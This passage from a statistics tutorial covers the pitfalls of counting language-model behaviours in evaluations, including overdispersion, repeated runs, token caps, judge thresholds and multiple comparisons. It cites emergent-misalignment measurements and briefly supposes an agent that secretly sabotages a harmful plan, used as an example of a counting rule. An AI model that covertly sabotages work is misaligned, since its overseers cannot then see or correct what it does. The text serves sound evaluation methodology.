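The error is serious for anyone who tests many event counts this way. Under the burst model in the table, about 37% of pairs of identical runs would give a Poisson p-value below 0.05, compared with at most 5% for a valid test.

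### Why events cluster

Overdispersion is variation in a count beyond what the binomial or Poisson model predicts. It is expected for events within an output, because each token a model draws changes the probabilities of later tokens. If a hedge near the start of an answer makes later hedges more likely, hedges will cluster. Failed commands will also cluster if one failure makes an agent more likely to try the same command again.

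In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how strong this dependence can be. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources: Wikipedia, books, and random strings of words. They repeated each sentence up to 100 times in the model's input and recorded the probability of each word in the next copy. After one earlier copy, the probability had risen for more than 90% of the words, and it kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. It rose faster for sentences that had a higher probability to begin with, which helps to explain why models that always choose the most probable token get stuck in loops.

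That model is tiny and old, but newer models show the same effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often both models repeated it. Loops that arose without this intervention usually grew from short words, such as "yeah" and "okay", that the model had already begun to overuse.

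Words also cluster in people's writing. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) describes the linguist Kenneth Church's finding that if a topical word appears in a text with probability $p$, it appears twice with a probability of about $p/2$. A word found in one text in 100 would therefore appear twice in about one text in 200, compared with one in 10,000 if occurrences were independent.

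The amount of clustering can depend on the length of the text. *A Gamma-Poisson Mixture Topic Model for Short Text* (2020) found no significant clustering in several collections of short texts, and concluded that a plain Poisson model was good enough for them. A count of hedges in one-sentence answers may therefore vary about as much as a Poisson model predicts, but a 2,000-token answer leaves much more room for hedges to cluster.

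### Clusters that repeat and clusters that don't

Counts can look clustered even when no event makes another more likely. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) points out that different texts may use a word at different rates. Seeing the word once is then some evidence that this text uses it often, so a reader should expect to see it again.

When hedges are concentrated in a few outputs, the reason affects how much the total varies between runs. Suppose a medical question always draws about 12 hedges and an arithmetic question never draws any. The total is stable because each question draws about the same number every time. If the medical question instead draws 12 hedges in one run and none in the next, the total will vary widely.

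In a single run with one output per prompt, a researcher may mistake lasting differences between prompts for instability. Telling the two apart requires at least two outputs for the same prompt, preferably more.

### The negative binomial

The usual model for overdispersed counts is the negative binomial. It starts from a Poisson distribution but lets the rate vary from output to output. If the rate has mean $\mu$ and variance $\alpha\mu^2$, the count has the ordinary Poisson variance $\mu$ plus the variance of the rate:

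$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, this is the Poisson model again. In the strict negative binomial model, the rate follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers.

Suppose answers contain 4 hedges on average and $\alpha$ is 0.5 for repeated answers to the same prompt. The variance per answer is $4 + 0.5 \times 16 = 12$, three times the Poisson variance. Over 50 answers, the total has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 24.5, compared with 14.1 under a Poisson model. A rise from 200 to 250 between two runs would be 2.5 standard deviations of the difference under the Poisson model, but only 1.4 under the negative binomial.

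Statisticians have long known that counts of hedging words vary more than a Poisson model predicts. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) revisits a 1960s study in which Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequencies of common words to work out who wrote the disputed *Federalist Papers*, a set of eighteenth-century political essays. Mosteller and Wallace found that the Poisson model fitted words such as "may" badly and that the negative binomial accounted for the excess variation.

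Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, used the negative binomial to study hedging by language models. They had three small open-weight models reply to 2,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, then counted how often the replies used terms from a list of hedges and similar words. They also trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activations to estimate whether it represented the writer of a message as competent.

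All three models hedged more when their activations indicated a less competent writer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the regression coefficient was −1.18. The regression models the logarithm of the expected count, so moving the classifier's output from 0 to 1 multiplies the expected number of hedges by $e^{-1.18}$, or about 0.31. A Poisson regression could have estimated a similar effect, but if hedges cluster within replies, its standard errors would have been too small, making the result look more certain than it was.

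Genetics provides a direct test of how much this matters. Balsubramani (2026), in *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts*, randomly split cells of the same type into two groups, so any difference in gene activity between the groups was due to chance. In this kind of A/A comparison, where both groups get the same treatment, tests at the 5% level should flag about 5% of the genes. Across 28 cell types, the median rate was 16.6% for tests that ignored overdispersion, 7.6% for tests based on a negative binomial for each gene, and 4.6% for the Dirichlet-multinomial, an overdispersed model for several counts that share a fixed total. These results are for cells rather than chatbot answers, but Balsubramani reports that clustering also inflates the variance of word counts in documents.

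When a count has a maximum, such as the number of sentences in an answer that contain a hedge, the beta-binomial serves the same purpose as the negative binomial. It lets the probability vary from output to output, as the negative binomial does with the rate. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) uses the beta-binomial for words that cluster within documents.

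### New prompts bring the binomial back

The binomial formula overstates the variation when the prompts stay the same. It is right, however, for a researcher who draws 50 new prompts for every run and generates one output for each. This follows from the law of total variance, which also lies behind Miller's split between the choice of prompts and the draw of the output. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the law gives

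$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \overline{p(1-p)}$$

where the bar over the last term means an average over prompts. Wang calls the part from the choice of prompts "data noise" and the part from repeated answers "prediction noise".

In the mixture of 40 prompts at 0.05 and 10 at 0.8, a count over 50 outputs has a total variance of 8. Choosing the prompts contributes 4.5 and drawing the outputs contributes 3.5. If every run uses the same prompts, the variance is only 3.5.

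New prompts also have to be independent of one another, and often they aren't. An evaluation with ten rewordings of each of five requests provides less information than one with 50 separate requests. Miller measured the effect on three established tests whose questions come in groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large. On a test that gives the same mathematics questions in several languages, it made the standard error 1.88 times as large. On another reading test, the standard error was only 10% larger.

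The share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between prompts is the intraclass correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \overline{p(1-p)}}$$

It is 0 when all prompts have the same probability and 1 when the result on each prompt never changes. For the mixture above, it is $4.5/8$, or 0.56.

### What five runs are worth

Researchers who run an evaluation several times often pool the answers. They treat five runs of 99 problems as 495 attempts and use the binomial formula to calculate an error margin. Zhou and colleagues show that this margin is wrong for both questions a researcher might be asking.

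GPT-4.1's pooled attempts gave a 95% confidence interval 8.6 percentage points wide. The correct interval was 18.2 points wide for the model's performance on new problems of the same kind, and 4.1 points wide for its average performance on these 99 problems. Across the 14 models with fully comparable settings, the pooled interval was typically too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the fixed set of problems.

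Both errors follow from the intraclass correlation, which had a median of 0.74. Five attempts at one problem mostly give the same result, so 495 attempts contain far fewer than 495 independent pieces of information about programming problems in general. With $R$ runs, the pooled interval for new problems is too narrow by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

which is 1.99 for five runs. For the fixed set of problems, the pooled formula makes the opposite mistake by treating lasting differences in difficulty as though the model drew them afresh in every run. That makes the interval too wide by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, or 1.98.

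The correct intervals changed how the models compared. Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16 models by score and resampled the problems. In 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models, they could not distinguish the two models at the 95% level.

Would more runs have helped? With $N$ problems and $R$ runs, the variance of the average score, seen as an estimate for new problems, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{R}\right)$$

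Extra runs shrink only the second term. For the median model, an unlimited number of runs would make the interval 14% narrower than a single run does, and for the model that would benefit most, 23% narrower.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on the price of a new problem. If a verified problem costs $c_p$ and a generated answer costs $c_g$, the most precise use of a fixed budget is about

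$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

runs per problem. On this benchmark, repeating starts to pay once a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs are ideal when it costs about 88 times as much. There is a better reason to repeat at least once: a single run can't show how much of the variance comes from each source. Two or three runs gave a usable, though rough, estimate.

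These figures apply to sampling at a low temperature on a set of problems that most models found either easy or impossible. A refusal test of borderline requests would have a lower intraclass correlation, so repeating each request would improve its precision more.

### Reading an intraclass correlation

Intraclass correlations vary widely for agents that use tools. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports values of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. At 0.30, most of the variation in single results comes from the agent getting different results on the same task.

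The paper sensibly recommends reporting the intraclass correlation next to accuracy. It also recommends trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation improves too, at least when replacing one part of an agent system. That rule is a mistake. The intraclass correlation depends on how much the tasks differ as well as on how consistent the agent is, so a model that solves nearly every task can have a low value simply because its success rate differs little between tasks. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 86.7% of its attempts and had an intraclass correlation of 0.66, while Qwen-Turbo passed 34.7% and had an intraclass correlation of 0.95. Under the proposed rule, a developer should distrust the 52-percentage-point gain from replacing Qwen-Turbo with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

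The figure also depends on what is compared. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates, separately for each task, how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between agent configurations rather than between runs of the same configuration. Pooling the raw scores across tasks would count differences between tasks as differences between configurations and raise the result above the value for any single task. The paper also separates runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt from runs that finished without one, because a few failed attempts can account for most of the variance.

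### When repetition helps a great deal

Wang appears to reach the opposite conclusion about repetition. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of answers to individual questions. In most cases, the variation between repeated answers was larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers made the comparison much more precise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from repeated answers. For a comparison of two versions of a model in training on software problems, it was about a sixth.

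The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues measured the uncertainty in one model's score, whereas Wang measured the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. A hard question is usually hard for both models, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation caused by question difficulty. It doesn't remove the random variation from sampling answers, because each model's answers are sampled independently.

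In the mixture of 0.05 and 0.8, the variance per prompt for one condition is 0.09 from the choice of prompts and 0.07 from the draw of the output. If a second condition has the same two variances, and its prompt probabilities have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the first, the variance of the difference between the conditions also has two parts. The part from the choice of prompts falls to $2 \times 0.09 \times (1-0.95) = 0.009$, and the part from the draws doubles to 0.14.

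With 50 prompts, going from one output per prompt to ten reduces the standard error of a single condition's rate from 5.7 to 4.4 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between the conditions from 5.5 to 2.1. Generating more outputs per prompt is therefore a good way to learn whether an added instruction changes how often a model refuses requests, but a poor way to learn how often it refuses them in general.

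Temperature explains some of the contrast too. Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the variance of a difference came from repeated answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2. The total variance was about the same at both temperatures. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which is close to the lower setting.

Lowering the temperature can move variance from the draw of the answer to the choice of questions. In Miller's illustration, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the choice of questions contributes 1/12 to the variance while the draw contributes 1/6. If the questions are true-or-false and the temperature drops to 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half. The choice of questions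 then contributes 1/4 and the draw contributes nothing. The total variance is unchanged, so the score is more repeatable but no better as an estimate for new questions.

Wang also found that, across many tests, a model's probabilities of success on individual questions roughly followed a U-shaped curve, with most questions near 0 or 1. The curve is a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the average probability. Under this distribution, randomness in drawing the outputs accounts for exactly half of the total variance. For 50 prompts with an average of 0.2, the count from one run would then have a standard deviation of 2, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 2.83. A difference of 7 or more would arise by chance about 2% of the time. However, all of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and refusals or hedges may not follow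 the same curve.

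## How do the token budget and the counting rule shape the count?

The chance models so far assume a fixed amount of text and a fixed definition of an event. In practice, two runs with the same token budget can contain very different amounts of text, because outputs stop at different lengths. The choice of counting rule can also affect a total as much as the choice of language model.

### The same cap, different lengths

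Let $B$ be the token budget, $L$ the length of an output, and $h(t)$ the probability of an event at token $t$ if the output is still running at that point. The expected count for one output is

$$E[C] = \sum_{t=1}^{B} P(L \ge t)\,h(t)$$

Each term multiplies the chance that the output reaches token $t$ by the chance of an event there. The formula holds even when events cluster, because overdispersion affects the spread of the count but not its average.

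If $h(t)$ is constant, the expected count is proportional to the average answer length. Suppose a model hedges 0.3 times per 1,000 tokens. Fifty answers that average 800 tokens make 40,000 tokens and should contain 12 hedges. If the answers average 1,200 tokens, the expected count is 18, although the model is no more likely to hedge at any point and the cap of 2,000 tokens hasn't changed.

The budget removes every term after $B$. This makes little difference to refusals, which usually come in the opening words, but it can hide a behaviour that comes late, such as a closing disclaimer or the loops an agent falls into after many steps. Suppose a model's answers would naturally range evenly from 0 to 4,000 tokens, with no events in the first 1,000 tokens and one event per 1,000 tokens after that. For 50 answers, the budget then determines the result:

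| Token budget | Expected events | Expected tokens | Events per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 43,750 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 75,000 | 0.42 |
| 4,000 | 56 | 100,000 | 0.56 |

The model is the same in every row, but a researcher who tested it with a budget of 1,000 tokens would conclude that it never shows the behaviour. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because the budget cuts off the part of the text where the events occur.

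### Counts and rates

Suppose one condition produces 12 events in 40,000 tokens and another produces 12 in 60,000. The counts are equal, but the rates are 0.30 and 0.20 per 1,000 tokens, so the second rate is a third lower.

With a small change, the coin-tossing test for two totals can compare these rates. If the underlying rate is the same in both conditions, each of the 24 events has a 40% chance of falling in the first condition, which has 40% of the text. The expected split is 9.6 to 14.4, and the probability of a split at least as unlikely as 12 to 12 is about 0.4. With so few events, chance could easily make one rate a third lower than the other.

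A rate is the better measure when the difference in length is incidental, for example because one condition happened to get a few more long answers. It can mislead when the treatment changes the length. Suppose the second condition adds an instruction to explain each step, and the model adds 400 tokens of explanation, without hedges, to each answer. A user still sees the same number of hedges per answer, but the rate falls by a third. An instruction to be brief raises the rate of anything that occurs once per answer, such as a disclaimer, because the answer is shorter.

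Raw counts can also mislead. If a treatment makes answers 50% longer and the model hedges as often per sentence as before, the count rises by 50%. A user who reads whole answers does see more hedges, but the increase isn't evidence that the model has become more cautious. A report should therefore give the count, the rate, the total number of tokens and the number of truncated outputs, so that readers can see which of them changed.

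Researchers can also compare the same stretch of text in both conditions, such as the first 500 tokens of every answer. This removes most of the effect of length if nearly all the answers are at least that long. Later stretches are harder to compare, because the answers that reach token 1,500 may come from different prompts in the two conditions.

### When truncation changes the result

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave the model Qwen3-8B 1,319 school mathematics problems with a cap of 512 tokens. With reasoning switched on, the model often used up the cap on its working. Only 37.4% of the outputs finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the truncated outputs, only 31.8% were correct, even though the researchers' software searched the unfinished text for a usable number. The overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two:

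$$0.374 \times 0.990 + 0.626 \times 0.318 = 0.569$$

With reasoning switched off, the answers averaged 152 tokens, nearly all of them finished, and 93.1% were correct.

Part of the gap between 99.0% and 31.8% arises because easy problems need less working, so their outputs are more likely to finish. But truncation explains much of the low overall score, since accuracy with reasoning on caught up with accuracy with reasoning off with a cap of 2,048 tokens. Excluding the truncated outputs would have given a misleading accuracy of 99%. Truncation can also distort comparisons between models. At 512 tokens, the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% with reasoning on, because fewer than 1% of its outputs finished.

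The same arithmetic applies to behavioural counts. Suppose the behaviour in the invented evaluation is a closing disclaimer, which appears in 35% of the answers that finish and in none of those that are cut off. If the answers get shorter, so that 40 of the 50 finish instead of 20, the expected count doubles from 7 to 14.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, give an example of a treatment that changes length. They tested small Qwen models on 30 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each and a cap of 16,384 tokens. Switching on reasoning raised the share of truncated attempts in English from 27.9% to 86.7%, and the share of problems solved at least once fell from 91.7% to 40.0%. On Turkish translations of the same problems, where 39.9% of attempts were truncated with reasoning on, the share solved fell only from 88.3% to 85.0%. When the researchers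 raised the English cap to about 65,000 tokens, the share solved with reasoning on rose to 96.7%, which suggests that the cap, rather than worse mathematics, caused the earlier fall.

A cap can also make very little difference. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers identify the problems that are hard for a model, defined here as those it solves at most 10% of the time. They sampled 128 answers from a small model to each of 1,023 mathematics problems, first with a cap of 1,024 tokens and then with a cap of 5,120. Truncation fell from 9.6% to 3.2% of answers. The two sets of hard problems had an overlap of 0.898, meaning that about 90% of the problems in either set were in both. Repeating the evaluation with the same cap gave an overlap of 0.877, so raising the cap fivefold changed the set no more than rerunning the evaluation did.

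The intervals around these two overlaps are wide, so the cap may still have had a small effect. A large effect was always unlikely, because the higher cap produced only about 6 extra correct answers in 100, and each one changes a problem's label only if the problem is close to the 10% threshold.

If the researcher counts outputs that show the behaviour, and an output that has shown it stays counted however it continues, a token cap can lower the count by at most one for each truncated output. If 7 of 50 outputs show the behaviour and 2 of the others hit the cap, the count for those same outputs could have been at most 9 without a cap. If 30 of the others hit the cap, the count could have been as high as 37, and the researcher should rerun the evaluation with a larger budget. A count of events has no such limit, because a single long output can contain any number of them.

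### An agent without room for its summary

An agent may have several token budgets, and running out of a minor one can end the whole attempt. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested the model Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents have to work out the rules as they play. The harness, or scaffold, controls what the model sees of earlier turns. The average score was 9 out of 100 with a harness that dropped the oldest turns, and 72 with one that summarised old turns and also sent back the model's earlier reasoning.

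To find out where the difference came from, Lencevicius also tested intermediate versions. One summarised old turns but did not send back the reasoning. Each summary request had a budget of 8,192 tokens, and in some runs the model used all of it on reasoning and returned an empty summary. After four empty summaries in a row, the run ended.

This happened twice on one game. Under the rules Lencevicius had set in advance, the second attempt counted. It cleared five of the six levels and scored 71.43. Lencevicius then raised the summary budget to 65,536 tokens and allowed one replacement run, which cleared three levels and scored 18.06.

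One of the study's predictions was that sending back the model's reasoning would account for at least half of the gap between the two harnesses. Whether the prediction holds depends on which run is used for one of 16 scores. Sending back the reasoning accounts for 57% of the gap with the replacement run, but only 35% with the earlier run.

The harness that dropped old turns scored 58.17 in one run and 18.11 in another on the same game with the same settings. A gap of this size can therefore arise without any change of budget, so we can't infer that the larger budget made the agent worse. Lencevicius reports the result both ways and discloses that the decision to replace the run came after its score was known. Researchers can reasonably either count or replace a run that exhausts its budget, but the choice can decide the result, so they should fix it in advance as part of the counting rule.

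### Word lists and thresholds

Once the outputs exist, the count depends on the counting rule. A list of hedging words that includes "may" will also pick up the month of May and sentences such as "you may enter", but it will miss hedges such as "I wouldn't bet on it". A program that applies the list always gives the same total for the same outputs, so the rule adds no random variation, but the same kinds of errors occur in every run.

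Many evaluations ask a model judge to score each output, then count the outputs on one side of a threshold. This is common in research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The judge typically rates each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned), and researchers count the answers that score below 30.

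Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored stored answers from one such model. They found that 26.87% were misaligned if a score of exactly 30 did not count and 42.00% if it did. In an evaluation of 50 outputs, these rates give counts of about 13 and 21. Many papers don't specify whether a score equal to the threshold counts.

The effect is so large because judges tend to give round scores. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 2,100 judged answers received only ten different scores, all multiples of five. Counting the answers below a threshold is then almost the same as counting how often the judge gave one particular score. The researchers switched to the average score for these measurements after a simulation showed it was more reliable than the count.

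As another remedy, Gupta and colleagues averaged all the scores the judge might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the single score it wrote. The average is rarely exactly 30, and the rate was 32.71% whether or not the threshold was included. This method needs the judge's token probabilities, which are not available for every model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, had to rule out GPT-6 Astra as a judge for this reason.

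Domingues and colleagues also provide the best evidence that thresholds can be harmless. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and ranked the models by how much their behaviour worsened. They repeated the ranking with 15 combinations of two thresholds, one for misalignment and one for excluding incoherent answers. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.984, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than one place.

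The two results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues measured the absolute rate for a single model, while Domingues and colleagues compared the order of models whose scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Moving a threshold raises or lowers all the models' rates together, so it seldom changes the order of models with very different scores. All the changes in order were among four models with scores between 0.197 and 0.236, so a researcher comparing two conditions with similar scores can't assume that the threshold doesn't matter.

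The threshold's effect on the result is easy to check when the scores are stored. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested five thresholds, from 20 to 40, on 509,453 existing scores without running the judge again. At every threshold, nearly all of the 75 models given the extra training showed less misalignment than before.

Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the threshold. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini on one set of answers, the misalignment rate rose from 3.72% to 8.02%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) had two judges rate the same 100 answers from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of them a 0 or a 10, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both judges put the two groups of models in the same order, but the difference between the groups was 1.04 points with Claude Haiku's scores and 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini's.

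### Rescoring and regenerating

Researchers can measure how much of the variation between runs comes from the judge by scoring the same stored outputs twice. They can measure the total variation by generating and scoring a new set of outputs.

Suppose 4 verdicts change when the judge scores the same 50 outputs again, and 16 change when the model answers the 50 prompts again and the judge scores the new answers. As before, the number of changes estimates the variance of the difference between two totals. In the second case that variance is about 16, of which the judge contributes about 4 and the model's variation about 12. Both estimates are rough because so few verdicts changed, and several repeats would improve them.

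The split helps the researcher decide whether to improve the scoring or generate more outputs. Scoring every output four times and using the average verdict would cut the judge's contribution to the variance from 4 to 1, but would lower the standard deviation of the difference only from 4 to 3.6. Generating more outputs would help much more. If rescoring had changed 12 verdicts instead of 4, better scoring would be the priority.

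Judges can also run out of tokens. Taşaltı and colleagues used judges to decide whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound, with three verdicts per answer. On one group of answers, the judge Gemma 4 reached its token limit in 33% to 54% of its judgments, usually before giving a verdict. An answer could therefore fail to win a majority without any judge having rejected it. With Gemma 4 as the judge, 5.7% of the problems had a correct answer but none with approved reasoning. When the researchers counted the interrupted judgments as approvals, that share fell by 93%. Some of those judgments would have ended in rejection, so the true share lies between the two figures. Any researcher with missing verdicts can calculate such a range by counting them first as events and then as non-events.

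### Errors that more runs don't remove

Random errors by a judge tend to cancel over many runs, but systematic errors don't. Two numbers describe the systematic part. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. If a fraction $\pi$ of outputs really show the behaviour, the expected fraction flagged is

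$$\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) checked the judge Claude Opus 4.8 against human labels on 320 outputs and found a sensitivity of 0.851 and a specificity of 0.989. If such a judge scored the invented evaluation, and the behaviour really occurred in 14% of outputs, it would flag 12.9% of all outputs on average, or 6.4 out of 50 instead of 7. Averaging a hundred runs would make the standard error tiny but would not correct the judge's error, so the average would stay very close to 6.4.

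At a true rate of 28%, the expected count would be 12.3 instead of 14, so the judge would also shrink the difference between the conditions from 7 to 5.9. The judge would overcount rare behaviours. At a true rate of 1%, it would flag 1.9% of outputs, and more than half of those flags would be false alarms.

When the sensitivity and specificity are known, a researcher can solve the formula for $\pi$ and correct the count. But both figures depend on which outputs are judged. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* also reports an audit in which a person checked 80 outputs from the paper's other experiments, including some that had scored close to the threshold. The person confirmed all 14 cases that the judge had flagged and found 20 that it had missed, so the judge had found only 41% of the cases in this deliberately difficult sample. All the missed cases came from the conditions meant to provoke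 misalignment and none from the controls, so the judge made the effect look smaller than it was. An error that differs between conditions can also create an effect where there is none, for example if a treatment makes the model phrase its refusals in a way that the judge fails to recognise.

Using several verdicts or several judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions and changed a number in the middle of the reasoning. Each of three judges scored every solution three times, and its majority verdict counted. The judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the damaged solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. Two of them did reject most solutions when only the final answer was wrong, accepting 18% and 34%. The judges were mostly checking whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, and each repeated the same mistake across its three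 verdicts.

High agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The two judges used by Domingues and colleagues agreed well with each other, at a kappa of 0.80. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect.) Their average kappas against human labels were only 0.59 and 0.60. Some of that gap arises because the human-labelled set contained many difficult cases and had a single annotator. Agreement with the human labels also varied widely between behaviours. One judge had a kappa of 1.00 for hostility to humans and 0.30 for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though each figure is based on at most a few dozen outputs.

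A counting rule can also be applied correctly and still mislead readers. Suppose researchers want to know how an agent responds when it discovers a harmful plan, but they count only secret sabotage. An agent that openly objects to the plan in its report and an agent that ignores the plan both get a count of zero. A reader who takes the count as a measure of whether the agent responds at all will think the two behave alike.

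A counting rule can just as easily overcount. Suppose a program checks an agent's output file after every step and records a violation if a required entry is missing. If the file starts out empty, the program records a violation for every agent that reads its instructions before writing anything. The count will be high and stable across runs, but meaningless as a measure of how often agents omit the entry.

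Repeating the evaluation would reveal neither problem. The surest way to find them is to read some outputs from every condition, including outputs that the rule did not flag, before running the full evaluation.

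## Why choose the primary metric before seeing the results?

Even with a sound counting rule, one evaluation can produce a dozen counts, such as refusals, hedges, apologies, disclaimers and repeated steps. Each count varies by chance, so each gives the researcher another opportunity to find a difference. A researcher who looks at all of them and bases the main conclusion on the most striking one will often report a chance difference as an effect.

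### Ten counts and no effect

Suppose a researcher adds an instruction that has no effect on the model, compares ten independent counts with and without it, and tests each at the 5% level. The chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The smallest of the ten p-values has a median of 0.067, so a value that would look fairly unusual for a single test is ordinary for the smallest of ten.

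The 40% figure is correct only if each test raises a false alarm exactly 5% of the time, which is rarely the case with small counts. With 21 events, the coin-tossing test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the split is 16 to 5 or more uneven, which happens by chance 2.7% of the time. Ten such tests have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm. Clustering raises the false-alarm rate, and by much more than small counts lower it. Under the earlier burst model, where each Poisson test had a 37% false-alarm rate, ten independent counts would give at least one false alarm 99% of the time.

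Counts from the same outputs are also rarely independent, because a long answer has more room for hedges, apologies and disclaimers. The table shows the effect of correlation for ten normally distributed test statistics, with all pairs equally correlated.

| Correlation | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.2 |
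| 0.5 | 29% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 10 |

When there are no real effects, ten tests at the 5% level produce half a false positive on average, whether or not the tests are correlated. If they are correlated, the false positives are concentrated in fewer studies, so a study that has one tends to have several. A researcher who finds four counts pointing the same way may treat them as four confirmations, even though a few unusually long answers produced all four.

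If the researcher names one count beforehand and tests it properly, the false-positive rate for the main conclusion goes back to 5%, no matter how many other counts the report includes. Without that commitment, Renor's headline figure could have been the 879 repeated calls from two stuck attempts.

### Runs, models and stopping points

Choosing among runs causes the same problem. If each of 50 prompts has a 0.2 probability of showing the behaviour, the count averages 10, but the highest of five runs averages about 13.3 and the lowest about 6.7. A researcher who runs both conditions five times and compares the lowest run of one with the highest run of the other will on average report a gap of 6.6 when there is no effect. That is nearly as large as the gap between 7 and 14 in the invented evaluation.

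The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of models. Testing every pair of $K$ models takes $K(K-1)/2$ tests (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026), so ten models need 45. Even if all ten behaved identically, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. Dropping prompts that "didn't work", or trying several word lists on the same outputs, adds comparisons that readers never see.

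When to stop collecting data is a less obvious choice. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated researchers who began with 10 observations in each of two conditions and tested again after adding one to each, stopping when the difference was significant or they reached 50 per condition. With no real effect, they found a significant difference 22% of the time. Testing only after every 20 additional observations per condition still gave 12.7%. People who study language models can easily collect far more than 50 observations, and someone who kept adding outputs and testing indefinitely would be certain to get a p-value below 0.05.

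### A song that made people younger

Simmons and colleagues showed that such choices can make a real experiment appear to support an impossible claim, in this case that listening to a song makes people younger. They reported that 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song and then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were 20.1 years old on average and the others 21.5 (p = 0.040).

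Every statement in that report was true, but it left out details that the researchers then published. They had tested 34 students, used a third song, and asked about many other things, including political orientation and Canadian quarterbacks. They had analysed the data after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

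Their simulations measured the effect of four such choices, starting from 20 observations per condition and no real effect:

| What the researcher is free to choose | False-positive rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Either of two measures with a correlation of 0.5, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per condition | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to report | 12.6% |
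| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues point out that it is unclear which choices contributed to a finding, or how many, which makes it hard to allow for the number of tests with a stricter significance threshold. In 2011 they asked authors to disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions. By their retrospective article (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018), they had come to favour preregistration, a dated record of the planned measures and analysis made before data collection. Researchers can use it to prove to a sceptic that they had planned an adjustment, such as one for fathers' ages.

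### One test, chosen after looking

Simmons and colleagues deliberately produced a false positive, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that honest researchers can have the same problem even if they run only one test.

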